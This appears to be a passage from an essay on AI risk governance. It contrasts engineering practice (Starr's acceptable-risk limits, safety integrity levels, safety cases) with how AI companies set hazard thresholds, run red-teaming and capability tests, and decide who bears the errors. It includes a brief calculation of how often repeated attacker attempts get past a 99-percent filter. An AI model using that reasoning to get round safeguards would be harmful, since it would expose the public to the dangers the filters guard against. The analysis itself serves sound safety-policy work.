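Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped create modern risk analysis, distinguished the technical task of estimating a risk from the social decision about how much of it to tolerate. He thought that in a democracy the technical expert's role ended with the estimate, and that it was a sign of autocracy when experts also made the decision. For nuclear power, he suggested an upper limit of 100 deaths a year per million people, about the level of risk people accept in everyday life.

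Once a limit exists, engineers work out how reliable the protective equipment has to be, often expressing this as one of four safety integrity levels. At the lowest level, a protective system fails between 1 and 10 percent of the times it is needed, and at the highest, between 0.001 and 0.01 percent. Engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use and environment.

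Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI companies depart from this practice. Google DeepMind's framework derives a target from the safety case, when the target should come first and the safety case should show that the system meets it. Companies also make claims, such as that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe," without defining their terms or giving a number. In cybersecurity, "red-teaming" means staging an attack to see whether an organization detects and resists it, but in AI it has come to mean prompting a model until it produces something harmful.

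In their view, these changes serve the companies that build and sell AI. The companies get to choose how much risk other people bear, and they defend loose limits as necessary for staying ahead of China.

The paper is about armed forces' own use of AI, for example to select targets. It criticizes capability evaluations in general but doesn't examine tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a network. Khlaaf and Myers West think AI systems need tests as specific as those in aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft. They argue that a score on general tasks can't show that a system is fit for a particular military job. They treat misuse of a technology as a different problem from failure of a system, though they accept that systematic safety thinking can improve capability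 evaluations.

Their point about who decides applies directly to hazard thresholds, which companies write themselves and mostly in words such as "significantly." The engineering numbers are harder to transfer, because equipment doesn't look for its own weak points and attackers do. A filter that stops 99 percent of dangerous requests would be on the border between the two lowest safety integrity levels. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is

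$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

An attacker who learns from each failure could do better than that.

For weapons, Starr's limit would also have to cover the probability of a single event with very many deaths, which engineers call societal risk. If an attack that kills 8 million of the world's 8 billion people had a 1 percent chance of happening each year, it would add an average of 10 deaths a year per million people. That is a tenth of Starr's upper limit for nuclear power, but few people would call it acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West associate heavy reliance on societal risk with autocracies and armies, and say that democracies combine it with limits on the risk to each individual. With pandemics, even a democracy would have to give societal risk a lot of weight.

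Two other parts of their argument fit recent events less well. They regard many claims about AI capabilities as speculative, but that view is harder to maintain about hacking after the break-ins of 2026. And the companies restricted Opus 4 and Astra under thresholds they had set themselves, though loose limits would have let them avoid doing so. Still, they could have chosen other thresholds.

### Who bears the errors

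Developers and evaluators can reasonably answer much of this by saying that imperfect tests are better than none. Khlaaf and Myers West themselves say that agreeing on acceptable risks can take years or decades, and new models appear every few months. Ho and Berg point out that the laboratory trials that might satisfy skeptics are hard to run for every release. Developers can also point to their stated policy of precaution when the tests leave doubt.

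Whether an imperfect test is better than none depends on what the developers would do without it. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 models could give an attacker serious help, and refusals and other faults caused 10 of those 100 to score low. Suppose the developers put safeguards only on models that score high. They would then protect 90 dangerous models, which is an improvement if they would otherwise have released every model without safeguards. But if they would otherwise have put safeguards on all 1,000, using the test means they release 10 dangerous models unprotected. Developers who claim that an imperfect test is better than none should therefore also state what they would have done without it.

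When a test misses a real danger, the people harmed could be anywhere, including in countries with no influence over the developer, and many will never have used the model. A false alarm mainly reduces the company's sales and keeps biologists and security staff from using a helpful tool.

The companies set the thresholds for Opus 4 and Astra and decided what to do about the results, and hardly any of the people at risk had a say. Jacobs and Wallach note that teachers often had no way to contest decisions based on their scores. Those teachers at least knew they had been scored, whereas people put at risk by a model may never learn that it was tested.

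Khlaaf and Myers West want new bodies that bring together civil society, legislatures and judges to decide how much risk is tolerable, including how many deaths. Until then, each company could publish the highest probability of serious danger at which it would still release a model without extra safeguards. Evaluators would then know how strong their evidence had to be, and the public would have a specific number to dispute.
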